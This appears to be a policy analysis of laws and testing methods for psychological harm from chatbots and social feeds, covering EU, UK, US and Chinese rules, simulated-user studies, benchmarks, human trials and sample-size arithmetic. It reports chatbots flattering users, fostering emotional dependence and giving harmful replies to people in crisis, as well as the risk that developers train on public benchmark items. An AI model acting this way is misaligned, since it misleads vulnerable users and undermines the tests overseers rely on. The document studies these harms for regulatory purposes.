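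TikTok had not performed the assessment or submitted a report before the launch, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU* (2024). On 5 August the Commission accepted two promises from the company and made them legally binding. According to the European Commission, TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme to get around the withdrawal. The case, the first the Commission closed under the DSA, ended after 105 days without a fine or a formal finding that TikTok had broken the law.

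A duty to produce a document can thus act faster than a duty to prove harm. The Commission only had to ask for a report that TikTok could not supply, without showing that paying people to watch videos makes them watch compulsively. Nobody seems to have found out whether the programme harmed anyone, and EU Reporter (2024) quotes Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge, as claiming only that it "could have had very addictive consequences". French and Spanish users already had the app when the Commission intervened, so the duty stopped the programme from spreading but did not keep it from the public. The case was also easier because TikTok had no assessment at all. If TikTok had submitted a long report, the Commission would have had to argue about whether it was good enough.

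### When the company has done its paperwork

That argument is now under way over TikTok's main app, but it is moving much more slowly. The Commission opened a wider investigation in February 2024 and reached its first findings on addictive design in February 2026. It provisionally concluded that features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos, broke the DSA. According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, these features could put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission also said that TikTok's risk assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

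On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings about TikTok's "For You" feed, which picks each user's next video. It argued that the feed leads people into "rabbit holes" by showing more clips about weight loss or mental health struggles to those who have already watched some. Officials quoted in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) said TikTok had identified some of these risks in its own assessments but had failed to analyse them properly or set suitable safeguards. The Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to what people say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and could still respond before a final decision, according to *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026).

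In May 2024 the Commission also opened a case against Facebook and Instagram that covers addictive design, and in February 2026 it opened one against the fashion retailer Shein, partly over points and rewards for engagement.

A critic could fairly say that under Article 34 a company assesses its own service and a regulator reviews the assessment years later. Defenders could reply that the assessments created a record. The February findings rely partly on the gap between what TikTok could have measured and what it chose to assess, and without the duty the regulator would have had no assessment to criticize. But Article 34 did not explicitly require TikTok to measure use at night in advance. Even a short list of minimum measurements would have prevented much of the dispute.

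### Britain and Utah

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 covers services where users can encounter one another's content, search engines, and sites that publish pornography. Providers in the first two groups must assess the risk from illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risk of harm to them from other content. The Act defines harm as physical or psychological. The children's assessment must also consider features that affect how much children use the service, such as videos that play automatically.

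A provider must carry out a further assessment before making "any significant change" to a service's design or operation. A new service has three months after it starts to complete its first assessment, so the Act requires an assessment before such a change but not before a launch. All providers must keep written records, and the largest must also send their assessments to Ofcom, the regulator, and publish summaries. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's guidance lists product testing, user research and the views of independent experts as evidence that a provider may use, particularly if its risks are hard to judge.

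The UK's Online Safety Act was designed mainly for content that users post, and chatbots fit it poorly. Ofcom explained in November 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or that users can create and share with others. A private conversation with any other chatbot could fall outside the Act, however harmful it became. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but these duties would not cover flattery or emotional dependence, because neither is illegal content.

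Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, covers far fewer products. It applies to chatbots that hold conversations like those between a client and a therapist, if the supplier presents them as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe they can. The law restricts advertising and the sale of users' data, and requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human. Fines are up to $2,500 per violation.

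A supplier accused of practising therapy unlawfully can defend itself by showing that it wrote a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. The policy must describe how the supplier tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards to ensure that its output poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed therapist would. The policy must also ensure that licensed therapists are involved in developing and reviewing the product.

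Of the laws discussed here, Utah's comes closest to setting a pass mark. The standard, a sensible one, is that a chatbot should be no riskier than the care it resembles. But nobody has produced a figure developers could test against for how often ordinary therapy makes people worse, and many people who use a chatbot would otherwise have no therapist. The testing is also optional. Skipping it is not an offence, but the supplier loses the defence if someone brings a claim, so a company that doubts anyone will sue has only a mild incentive to test.

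### New York and Congress

New York's 2025 law on AI companions, in force since November of that year, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. It does not require operators to assess or test their products, including whether these safeguards work.

Bills in the US Congress have taken other approaches. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors, so developers would have no reason to test them on that group. The Kids Online Safety Act, reintroduced in May 2025, covers depression and compulsive use, and would require large platforms to publish annual reports based on independent audits of products already in use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is closest in form to a pre-release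 test. It would bar developers from deploying the most powerful models unless they took part in a federal testing programme, but the tests would mainly cover dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile powers, rather than psychological harm to ordinary users.

### Which law covers a general-purpose assistant?

California's and China's laws differ on whether anyone must assess a general-purpose assistant for emotional harm if the developer never advertised it as a companion but some people use it as one. For example, a student might use the assistant for chemistry homework and to plan a trip, then confide in it about a break-up every night for the rest of the month.

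California defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do. The definition in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* covers a chatbot that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship across several interactions, even if no one intends that use. Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude in *Adam's Law* that the law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots if they can recall past interactions and meet social needs when prompted. The exceptions include customer-service bots, certain bots in video games and stand-alone voice assistants. If the student is under 18 and the operator admits children, the assistant very likely needs an assessment, including for its use in chemistry homework.

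A developer probably could not avoid SB 1119 by switching off a chatbot's memory. SB 1119 requires operators to disable persistent memory for children by default and still regulates those chatbots, so it would make little sense if complying with that rule exempted a product. A system built without any memory would have a better case for exemption.

Whether China's measures cover a service depends on what it provides. They exclude question-answering, work assistants and educational tools, unless these involve continuing emotional interaction. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) lists AI companionship, virtual partners and psychological counselling as typical services within scope. The student's assistant seems to fall outside the measures on Monday and may fall within them by the end of the month. The measures do not specify how many users must confide in an assistant, or how often, before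 emotional interaction counts as part of the service and not just as something the user does.

China's rules on AI companions led ByteDance and Alibaba to announce that they would shut down features in their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, that let users build characters with fixed personalities, including companions. Alibaba told Qwen users that it would disable humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July, and ByteDance told Doubao users that the agent feature would go offline on 15 July, according to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Tencent had already removed a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao in June. ByteDance's notice directed Doubao users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026).

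A regulator might count this as a success, because the provider can assess the emotional product in its own app without also reporting on unrelated features such as spreadsheet functions. But people can still confide in the general assistant. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment, which would be about 1.5 million people out of a billion. A separate companion service with that many users would far exceed China's threshold of 100,000 monthly users, but the same people using a general assistant might not trigger an assessment.

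Nobody seems to have assessed the harm that the Chinese withdrawals could also do to users. Qwen's users were to lose access to their agents' settings and past conversations, and some people protested at the loss of their chat histories. Replika's users had mourned a change to their companions in 2023. A law that requires an assessment only before a company adds an emotional feature does not cover the harm from removing one.

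New York's 2025 law takes a third approach, based on design. It covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The student's assistant might remember past interactions and keep up a personal dialogue without ever asking an unprompted question, so its developer could argue that the law does not apply.

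For a duty to test for psychological harm, California's approach seems the better starting point, because people can become attached to a product even if nobody marketed it to them as a companion. Its drawback is its breadth, but a sensible rule could keep the broad definition and require more testing where there is more evidence of emotional use. For example, a homework tool with few emotionally attached users would get a short check, while a companion app would get a long one.

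### When is an update a "substantial modification"?

SB 1119 defines a substantial modification as a new version, release or other update that "materially changes" a chatbot's functionality or performance. Adding a memory or a voice would surely qualify, but correcting a spelling mistake in a menu would not. Retraining is harder to classify because it can alter a chatbot's personality while leaving every function in place.

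OpenAI expected its sycophantic GPT-4o update to be a fairly subtle change. A lawyer asked on the eve of the release whether it "materially changed performance" could honestly have said no, although a week later the answer was plainly yes. The wording leaves unclear whether the developer's expectation or the actual effect should count. If only expectation counts, the law will not require an assessment for updates whose effects surprise their developers, but if the effect counts, a developer may not know that it needed an assessment until it has done one.

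The same episode shows the risk of reading SB 1119 very broadly. OpenAI's first repair, a change to the model's standing instructions, was also an update that deliberately altered the chatbot's behaviour. The law has no express exception for urgent repairs, so a cautious operator might delay a fix to complete the assessment. Returning to the previous version should be easier, since the operator would already have assessed it. The law also allows a single assessment for a set of comparable chatbots, which could cover small variations planned in advance.

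The other laws have the same difficulty. In China, a change triggers an assessment only if it is major and results from new technology or applications. A provider that retrained its model by familiar methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could argue that the technology was not new. Han Kun (2025), writing about a draft with the same trigger, noted that "major change" was open to interpretation, while a launch or a user threshold was easy to recognise. The DSA's trigger depends on risks that the company has already identified, so an unforeseen danger may not prompt an assessment before the next annual one. TikTok Lite was an easier case because it was a new app that paid people to watch videos, which would be hard to present as a minor update.

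Ofcom gives the most practical guidance. It advises British providers to treat a change as significant if, for example, it affects a substantial proportion of users or a vulnerable group such as children, or makes existing safeguards less effective. Almost any retraining of a popular chatbot's main model would affect enough users to count. This would cover updates like GPT-4o's, but it would also require frequent assessments.

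A legislator could reduce the burden by requiring a short check before the full assessment. Before releasing any change to the model or its standing instructions, developers would have to run a short, fixed set of test conversations. A marked change in flattery, encouragement of dependence or responses to a crisis would trigger the full assessment. Developers could make urgent repairs first and file the results within days. The trigger would then depend on a measurement and much less on what the developer expected. The check would still miss harms that the fixed conversations did not cover, so a regular assessment like the DSA's annual one would remain useful.

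### Whether these laws require tests on people

A trial with human participants could support an assessment under several of these laws, but none of them makes one compulsory for psychological harm.

| Law | Tests on people for psychological harm | What the law or its guidance provides |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1119 | Allowed as evidence | Operators choose their evaluations; the only compulsory tests on people check whether children and parents can find and use safety features |
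| China, Interim Measures | Not mentioned | Providers may use a state-supported sandbox for technical and security testing |
| EU, Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Allowed as evidence | A recital asks companies to test their assumptions with the groups most affected |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Allowed as evidence | Ofcom's guidance includes product testing and user research |
| Utah, HB 452 | Allowed as evidence | A supplier that wants the legal defence must test the chatbot's output before release, by a method it chooses |
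| New York, 2025 companion law | Not mentioned | The law requires safeguards but no assessment |

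## What would count as a test

The Californian, European and British laws let developers test a chatbot for psychological harm in many different ways. At one extreme, a language model plays a troubled user and a second model grades the chatbot's replies, which is quick and puts nobody at risk. At the other, thousands of people use the product for weeks while researchers track their loneliness or friendships.

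### Simulated users

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL, which uses 30 simulated users. Each has one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) and one of six things a user might want, such as agreement with a distorted belief, help with a risky plan or a closer bond with the chatbot. Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, which made 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Another language model then scored the replies from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk.

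Worrying replies were common, especially to simulated users with psychosis or mania, and they got worse as conversations went on. Newer models mostly did better than older ones. The chatbots gave much safer replies to simulated users with no mental health problem, so a developer that tested only with such users would miss much of the danger.

A model gives these scores, so the researchers checked them by asking 27 doctors to rate 375 of the exchanges without seeing the model's ratings. The correlation between a doctor's rating and the model's was 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation between two doctors rating the same exchange was 0.41. The model therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other, but this is a low standard because the doctors disagreed so much. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. One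 of the paper's lead authors, a psychiatrist, scored a third of the full conversations and agreed with the model more closely (0.73), but had also helped to design the test.

The doctors found the simulated users believable and judged only 1% of their messages clearly artificial. But the researchers had told these users to provoke a failure, so the scores do not measure how often a real person would encounter one. The researchers also tested the chatbots through developers' programming interfaces, without the memory, standing instructions and extra filters of the consumer apps.

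Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public products themselves. Most of the team work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. Their simulated users, who ranged from teenagers to an elderly person, held 960 conversations about suicide with Character.AI, Replika and four general assistants. The companion apps averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behaviour per conversation, and the general assistants averaged 5.0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did best, at 2.1 and 1.4, but nearly half of the conversations with each contained at least one instance. A regulator that allowed no instances would have failed every product in the study. Six experts reviewed the automated judge's definitions of harmful behaviour, which is a weaker check than comparing its ratings with their own.

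In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, a third team (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to have contributed to suicide, psychosis, anorexia or another severe outcome. They varied the user's age, sex and income to produce 2,160 scenarios, and tested four models on them. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified 37% of the replies as making harm more likely. More than half of the harmful replies came early in a crisis, when the user had only hinted at distress.

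The researchers wrote all the users' messages in advance, so the simulated person got worse however well the chatbot answered. Their test can therefore show whether a chatbot responds properly to someone in decline, but not whether it causes or prevents the decline. GPT-5-mini marked the answers, and the researchers left comparing its marks with clinicians' judgments to future work. They acknowledged that GPT-5-mini might favour OpenAI's models, and GPT-5 did score highest.

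A developer that passed tests like these could say that its chatbot avoids known mistakes with the kinds of people researchers thought to simulate, but not that real users are not harmed.

### Behaviour benchmarks

Benchmarks of social behaviour can come closer to real use by starting from messages people have sent. EUDAIMONIA, the benchmark from Huang and colleagues, contains 969 opening messages based on a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. A third are unchanged, and language models rewrote the rest to make faults more likely. A model then checks each reply for breaches of the benchmark's design code, such as unprompted flattery or claims to have a body. The benchmark has 3,147 checks, and Grok-4.7 had the lowest breach rate, at 13.8%.

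The researchers chose messages that earlier models had handled badly, so 13.8% is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter. They also acknowledge that a breach indicates risk but does not prove harm, so passing the test would have the same limits as any surrogate endpoint.

A benchmark is useful because a developer can run it on every update. But developers can also train their models on public test messages, so Huang and colleagues kept a second set of 229 longer conversations secret. Models ranked broadly the same on this set, but Claude Opus 4.7 fell from fifth to eleventh and Claude Opus 4.6 from sixth to fourteenth, mainly because they flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in longer conversations. SB 1119 lets operators rely on public benchmarks alone if they justify it, but a regulator that used a benchmark would need secret test material, including conversations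 that continue past the first reply.

### Short experiments on people

An experiment lasting less than an hour can show whether a system's behaviour has any immediate effect on people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their past with a chatbot over eight exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a flattering model, which endorsed what they had done, or one that disapproved.

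Participants who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. Telling people the reply came from an AI did not protect them. Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and said they were more likely to come back for advice.

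No group received a neutral reply, because the researchers had found that people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of flattery, which may have made people stubborn, from the effect of criticism, which may have made them sorry. It also measured intentions straight after the chat, not whether anyone later apologised or lost a friend.

A chatbot that passed such a test would not noticeably distort people's judgment in one sitting. That is useful to know before releasing a new personality, and a developer could find out within days. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require audits of models' behaviour before deployment, using measures like theirs, but they do not propose repeating the experiments on people for each model.

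### Trials lasting weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to nine groups. The groups combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (any topic, set personal topics or set impersonal topics). The endpoints, measured by questionnaire, were loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

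On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but also socialised slightly less. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, and the researchers say that holidays or the season might explain both. The people who used it most ended up lonelier and more dependent, but they chose how long to use it, so heavy use may not have been the cause.

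The comparison between voice and text should be more reliable, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that voice users were less dependent and had less problematic use than text users. However, the adjustment undoes some of the benefit of randomising. People used the expressive voice for about 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If longer conversations are harmful, adjusting for time leaves out any harm the voice caused by keeping people talking. A regulator should ask for a comparison of everyone assigned to each version, without adjusting for how long they used it.

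The average participant used ChatGPT for 5.3 minutes a day, and dependence scores started near the bottom of the scale. The trial therefore provides little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for three hours every night.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 2,028 British adults. The researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and relationship-seeking. Each participant talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

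At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, they grew sadder when conversations ended, and the sadness increased faster with the warm versions. The researchers conclude that people came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. They found no discernible benefit to psychological or social health after four weeks.

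*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment in which 1,364 Americans were assigned to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They spent as much time with other people as before, so a test that measured only social time would have missed this difference. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled the satisfaction measure exploratory, so the result needs replicating.

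Passing a trial like these would be much better evidence than a good benchmark score. The developer could say that the average volunteer, using the product lightly for a month, did no worse than the comparison group. But the trial could not rule out rare harms, which would take far more participants to detect.

### A/B tests that ask about harm

A developer could turn an ordinary A/B test into a test for harm by inviting a random sample of the users on each version to answer questions about mood, sleep and contact with friends, before the change and at intervals afterwards. It would compare everyone in the two groups, including those who had stopped using the product. No other test is as close to real life, because people use the actual product for as long as they like and discuss whatever is on their minds.

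Measuring only what users like, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, could mislead a developer even about a version that is not sycophantic. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people later enjoyed the warm versions less than their early ratings suggested. A survey after a month would partly correct for this.

Surveys can miss the people who were harmed, because those people may not answer. Suppose a new version makes 50 of 1,000 users so unhappy that they delete the app and ignore its messages. The average mood of the remaining 950 could look better than the average under the old version. The developer would need to contact people outside the app, perhaps pay them to reply, and report how many dropped out of each group. It should also publish its questions and finishing date in advance, so that it cannot choose the most flattering result afterwards.

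A good result would show that the new version was no worse than the old one for those users over that period. Because part of the public would already be using the product, this method alone would meet only the looser demand in McLean's testimony, for testing before deployment "at scale". The test also raises the question of whether those users agreed to take part.

### Slow harm and products that adapt

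The longest of these trials lasted four weeks. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so a three-week trial might have missed it. A teenager's loss of social skills could take years to become visible. But if a developer ran a year-long trial before each release, competitors would overtake the product well before the trial ended. If the developer released the product first, it would probably replace the version under test before the results came in.

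A developer could instead run a short trial before release and keep following the same people afterwards, while a small group stayed on the older version. This would give regulators better evidence for withdrawing a harmful product than complaints alone, though it would not stop the product from reaching the public.

Many products also change with each user. The same chatbot may become a quite different companion for two people because it remembers different things about them. Most of the tests remove this feature. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested models without the memory feature of the consumer versions, and Ibrahim and colleagues wiped the chatbot's memory after every conversation. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats, and found that this made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people thought it was. This is mildly reassuring,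 but a month of short chats gives a model much less personal information than two years of intimate ones.

A recommender feed adapts to each user, so a tester who opened a new account and looked at the first 20 videos would learn very little. It would be better to create accounts, use them to linger on clips about dieting, say, and record what the feed offers after an hour and after a week. This would test how the feed adapts, which is what the European Commission objects to in its findings on TikTok's "rabbit holes". Testers could do something similar with chatbots by giving simulated users a long invented history.

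### The choice of comparison

In a hypothetical example, 8% of people without a chatbot become clearly more depressed over three months, compared with 10% of people using a company's old version, 10% using its new version and 13% using a rival's product. The new version does worse than no chatbot, but no worse than the old version and better than the rival's product, so it will pass if the law lets the company choose the comparison.

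Comparing users with people who are not given the chatbot comes closest to showing whether the product harms people, but it is difficult to do. People refused one chatbot can easily open another, and people who know they were refused it may answer questions differently. Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group should do instead. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks of using Replika with a non-AI activity, and mentions an earlier study that told its comparison group to use AI and the internet as usual.

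*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises what appears to be the same Replika trial. The 183 participants either chatted with Replika or played word games every day, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships compared with the games. Four weeks after the trial, the games had proved more habit-forming. Giving both groups a daily task was sensible because the routine of taking part could not then explain a difference between them. But Replika might have compared less well if the other group had spent the time phoning a friend.

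Comparing a new version with the older one is easier and suits most updates, but it can miss a gradual decline. Ten updates in a row could each be worse than the last by too little for any test to detect, and the tenth could be much worse than the first. A legislator could prevent this by also requiring comparison with a fixed reference, such as the last version that did acceptably when compared with using no chatbot. Comparison with a rival is the weakest basis for a safety rule, because if every company's chatbot flatters its users, they will all pass.

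The choice also affects how to read the existing studies. Ibrahim and colleagues' result on social satisfaction comes from comparing flattering AI with neutral AI. It is a good reason to make chatbots flatter less, but by itself it does not show that people would be better off without chatbots.

### When one user's version affects another

Randomised trials normally assume that one person's treatment does not affect anyone else. This is roughly true of private conversations with a chatbot, though they might also affect the user's partner. It is often false on social platforms, where people see what others post.

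Suppose a platform tests a feed that rewards angry posts, and gives it to a random half of its users. Those users write angrier posts, and their friends in the other half read them. If both groups become equally miserable, the test will find no effect. A test that takes an app away from individual users can also mislead, because a teenager who is the only one to lose access may feel left out, even though the whole class might be happier if nobody had the app.

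When users affect one another, researchers randomise whole groups, such as schools, towns or clusters of accounts that mostly interact with one another. Everyone in a group gets the same version, so most of the effects that users have on each other stay within the group. Some still spread between groups, because pupils have friends at other schools. The method also needs many groups, since a trial of 100,000 pupils in 20 schools gives much less precise results than one that assigns 100,000 people individually.

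Facebook's early expansion came close to this design by accident, because the company opened the site to American colleges one after another. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin later compared health surveys from students at colleges that got Facebook earlier and later, and found that mental health worsened after it arrived. The evidence is weaker than a trial's because Facebook did not choose the order at random, but it includes the effects of a whole campus joining, which an ordinary A/B test would have missed. A platform that plans to release a feature in stages could choose the order of towns or schools by lottery with little extra effort.

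### Do simulated results predict outcomes in people?

If simulation scores predicted psychological harm in real users, a regulator could approve most updates based on a simulation that takes a day. The simulation studies described here do not establish whether the scores can predict this harm. The doctors who checked SIM-VAIL's scores were judging text, and Weilnhammer and colleagues say that their results are not clinical predictions for individual users.

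The best evidence so far that a benchmark score has some connection to effects on people is for flattery. Cheng and colleagues measured how often models endorse what users have done, then showed that such endorsement shifts people's judgment. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues adds evidence of a small effect on social satisfaction.

Two other results suggest caution about grading only a chatbot's replies. Kirk and colleagues found that users became more attached to moderately warm versions than to the warmest ones. A developer that toned down an extremely warm chatbot would therefore score better on a benchmark that penalises warmth, but might make its users more attached. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, software that classified ChatGPT's messages detected more empathy and more encouragement to see other people in text than in the voice modes. Yet Fang and colleagues found that text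 users were lonelier and more dependent than voice users after adjusting for time spent. That adjustment is questionable, as explained above, but a regulator that had graded only the replies would probably have preferred text.

Researchers could check the simulation directly by taking several versions of a chatbot that people have already used in a trial, running simulated users on each, and seeing whether the simulation ranks the versions in the same order as the human results. The five versions that Kirk and colleagues built would be a good start, because they are variants of Llama 3.1 70B, which SIM-VAIL has already tested in its ordinary form.

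## How many people, and which people

OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the 981 people in its trial with the MIT Media Lab were typical users, fewer than one would have shown such signs in any given week. A chatbot that doubled the risk would have produced much the same results in that trial as one that didn't. The researchers were studying loneliness and dependence, for which a thousand people can be enough. A test meant to catch psychosis or suicide attempts needs far more participants, or better-chosen ones.

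### What it means to find no cases

Suppose 3,000 people use a new chatbot for a month and none of them attempts suicide. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no attempts would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. Accepting a 5% risk of error, the developer can say only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Among 100 million users, that could still mean nearly 100,000 attempts a month. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three gives the upper limit on the true rate as about 3 divided by n when no cases occur among n people.

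Drug regulators face the same limits. The European Medicines Agency's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline better known as ICH E1, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. Regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed that about 1,500 people should have taken such a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The guideline notes that if none of those 100 has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3%, which follows from the rule of three. The regulators and companies also accepted that the testing would not characterise harms rarer than about 1 in 1,000 patients.

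The figure of 1,500 was meant for drugs and may not suit a chatbot law. The guideline relies on evidence that most side effects of drugs first appear within a few months, and nobody knows whether that holds for the loss of friendships or social skills. The guideline also lists exceptions that call for more people or longer studies, including four that arguably apply to companion chatbots: drugs whose harms may develop late, drugs resembling others that have caused a particular rare harm, drugs with small or uncertain benefits, and drugs that might add to an illness that is already common.

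When the guideline was written, Japan accepted as few as 500 patients for some drugs because it required companies to keep monitoring patients after release. This compromise in the guideline would suit digital products better than it suits drugs, because a chatbot developer can follow its users more easily than a drug maker can. A law could ask for a smaller trial if the developer made a serious commitment to keep monitoring them after release.

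### Comparing two groups

Even with a comparison group, researchers need to allow for luck. If 12 of 1,000 people with a chatbot become seriously depressed, against 8 of 1,000 without it, the gap could easily be due to chance, because the two numbers would rarely be exactly equal even if the chatbot were harmless.

Researchers therefore decide in advance how large a gap must be before they stop attributing it to luck. They usually set the threshold so that the gap would exceed it, in either direction, in only 5% of trials of a harmless product. Statistical power is the chance that the gap will exceed the threshold when the product does cause harm of a given size. The usual target is 80%, so one in five trials of a product that harmful will miss the harm.

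For outcomes that people either have or don't have, the number needed in each group is approximately:

n = 7.84 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 is the share of people harmed in the comparison group and p2 is the share harmed among users of the product. The terms in square brackets represent the chance variation in the two groups. 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference between p1 and p2, a trial needs roughly four times as many people to detect a difference half as large.

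For scores on a questionnaire, the formula becomes n = 15.68 / d², where d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are, and typically about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the average. If the standard deviation on a depression questionnaire is 5 points, a d of 0.1 is a difference of half a point.

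| Harm the trial must detect | Comparison group | With the product | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly worse average score | Average score | 0.1 standard deviations worse | About 1,570 |
| More people becoming clearly more depressed | 8% | 10% | About 3,200 |
| Twice as many people with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.14% | About 33,600 |
| A quarter more people with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.0875% | About 403,000 |

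The largest companies have enough users to run large trials. A trial to detect a doubling from 0.07% needs about 67,200 people in total, less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's weekly users. A start-up could not run it, and a Chinese companion app that had just reached 100,000 monthly users, the point at which it must file an assessment, would have to enrol two-thirds of them.

Even that trial would have only about a one in eight chance of detecting a 25% rise, which among a billion users would mean 175,000 more people showing signs in a given week.

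A small trial can miss a real effect. This gives a company good reason to recruit enough patients when it is trying to prove that its drug works, but a reason to recruit too few when it is looking for harm in its own product. If a law required only "no significant increase" in harm, the cheapest way to pass would be to test 50 people. To prevent this, the law would have to set a minimum statistical power for each endpoint, or make the developer show that any harm is below a stated limit. Raising the power from 80% to 90% takes about a third more people.

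Trials of social platforms may have to assign whole schools or towns to a version, which requires even larger samples. Pupils at the same school tend to have similar scores, so each extra pupil adds less information. Researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of pupils per school and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between schools. With 1,000 pupils per school and a ρ of 0.01, the multiplier is about 11. Each group then needs about 17,200 pupils, or 18 schools, instead of 1,570 people.

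### What OpenAI's 0.07% counts

In an October 2025 announcement, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate is based on signals in conversations, not diagnoses, since nobody examined the users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The two groups overlap somewhat. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, so a company that reported messages instead of people could make the problem look seven times rarer.

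OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and as of December 2026 it does not appear to have published a newer rate. Some of the flagged users are false alarms, which OpenAI says it must tolerate to catch enough real cases. If 1 person in 10,000 has a condition and a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others, it will flag about ten healthy people for every ill one. False alarms also mean that a trial needs many more participants. If half of the 0.07% were false alarms, and the product did not affect their number, doubling the real cases would raise the flagged share only to 0.105%, and each group would need about 112,000 people instead of 33,600. Asking clinicians to interview the flagged participants would probably cost less than recruiting another 150,000 people.

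A longer trial could need fewer people. If the same people showed signs every week, the share affected at some point during a 12-week trial would remain 0.07%. If different people did so each week, the share would reach about 0.84%, and a trial could detect a doubling with about 2,800 people in each group. The true figure presumably lies between these extremes, and OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing how often the same users show signs in more than one week.

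### A trial of 70,000 infants

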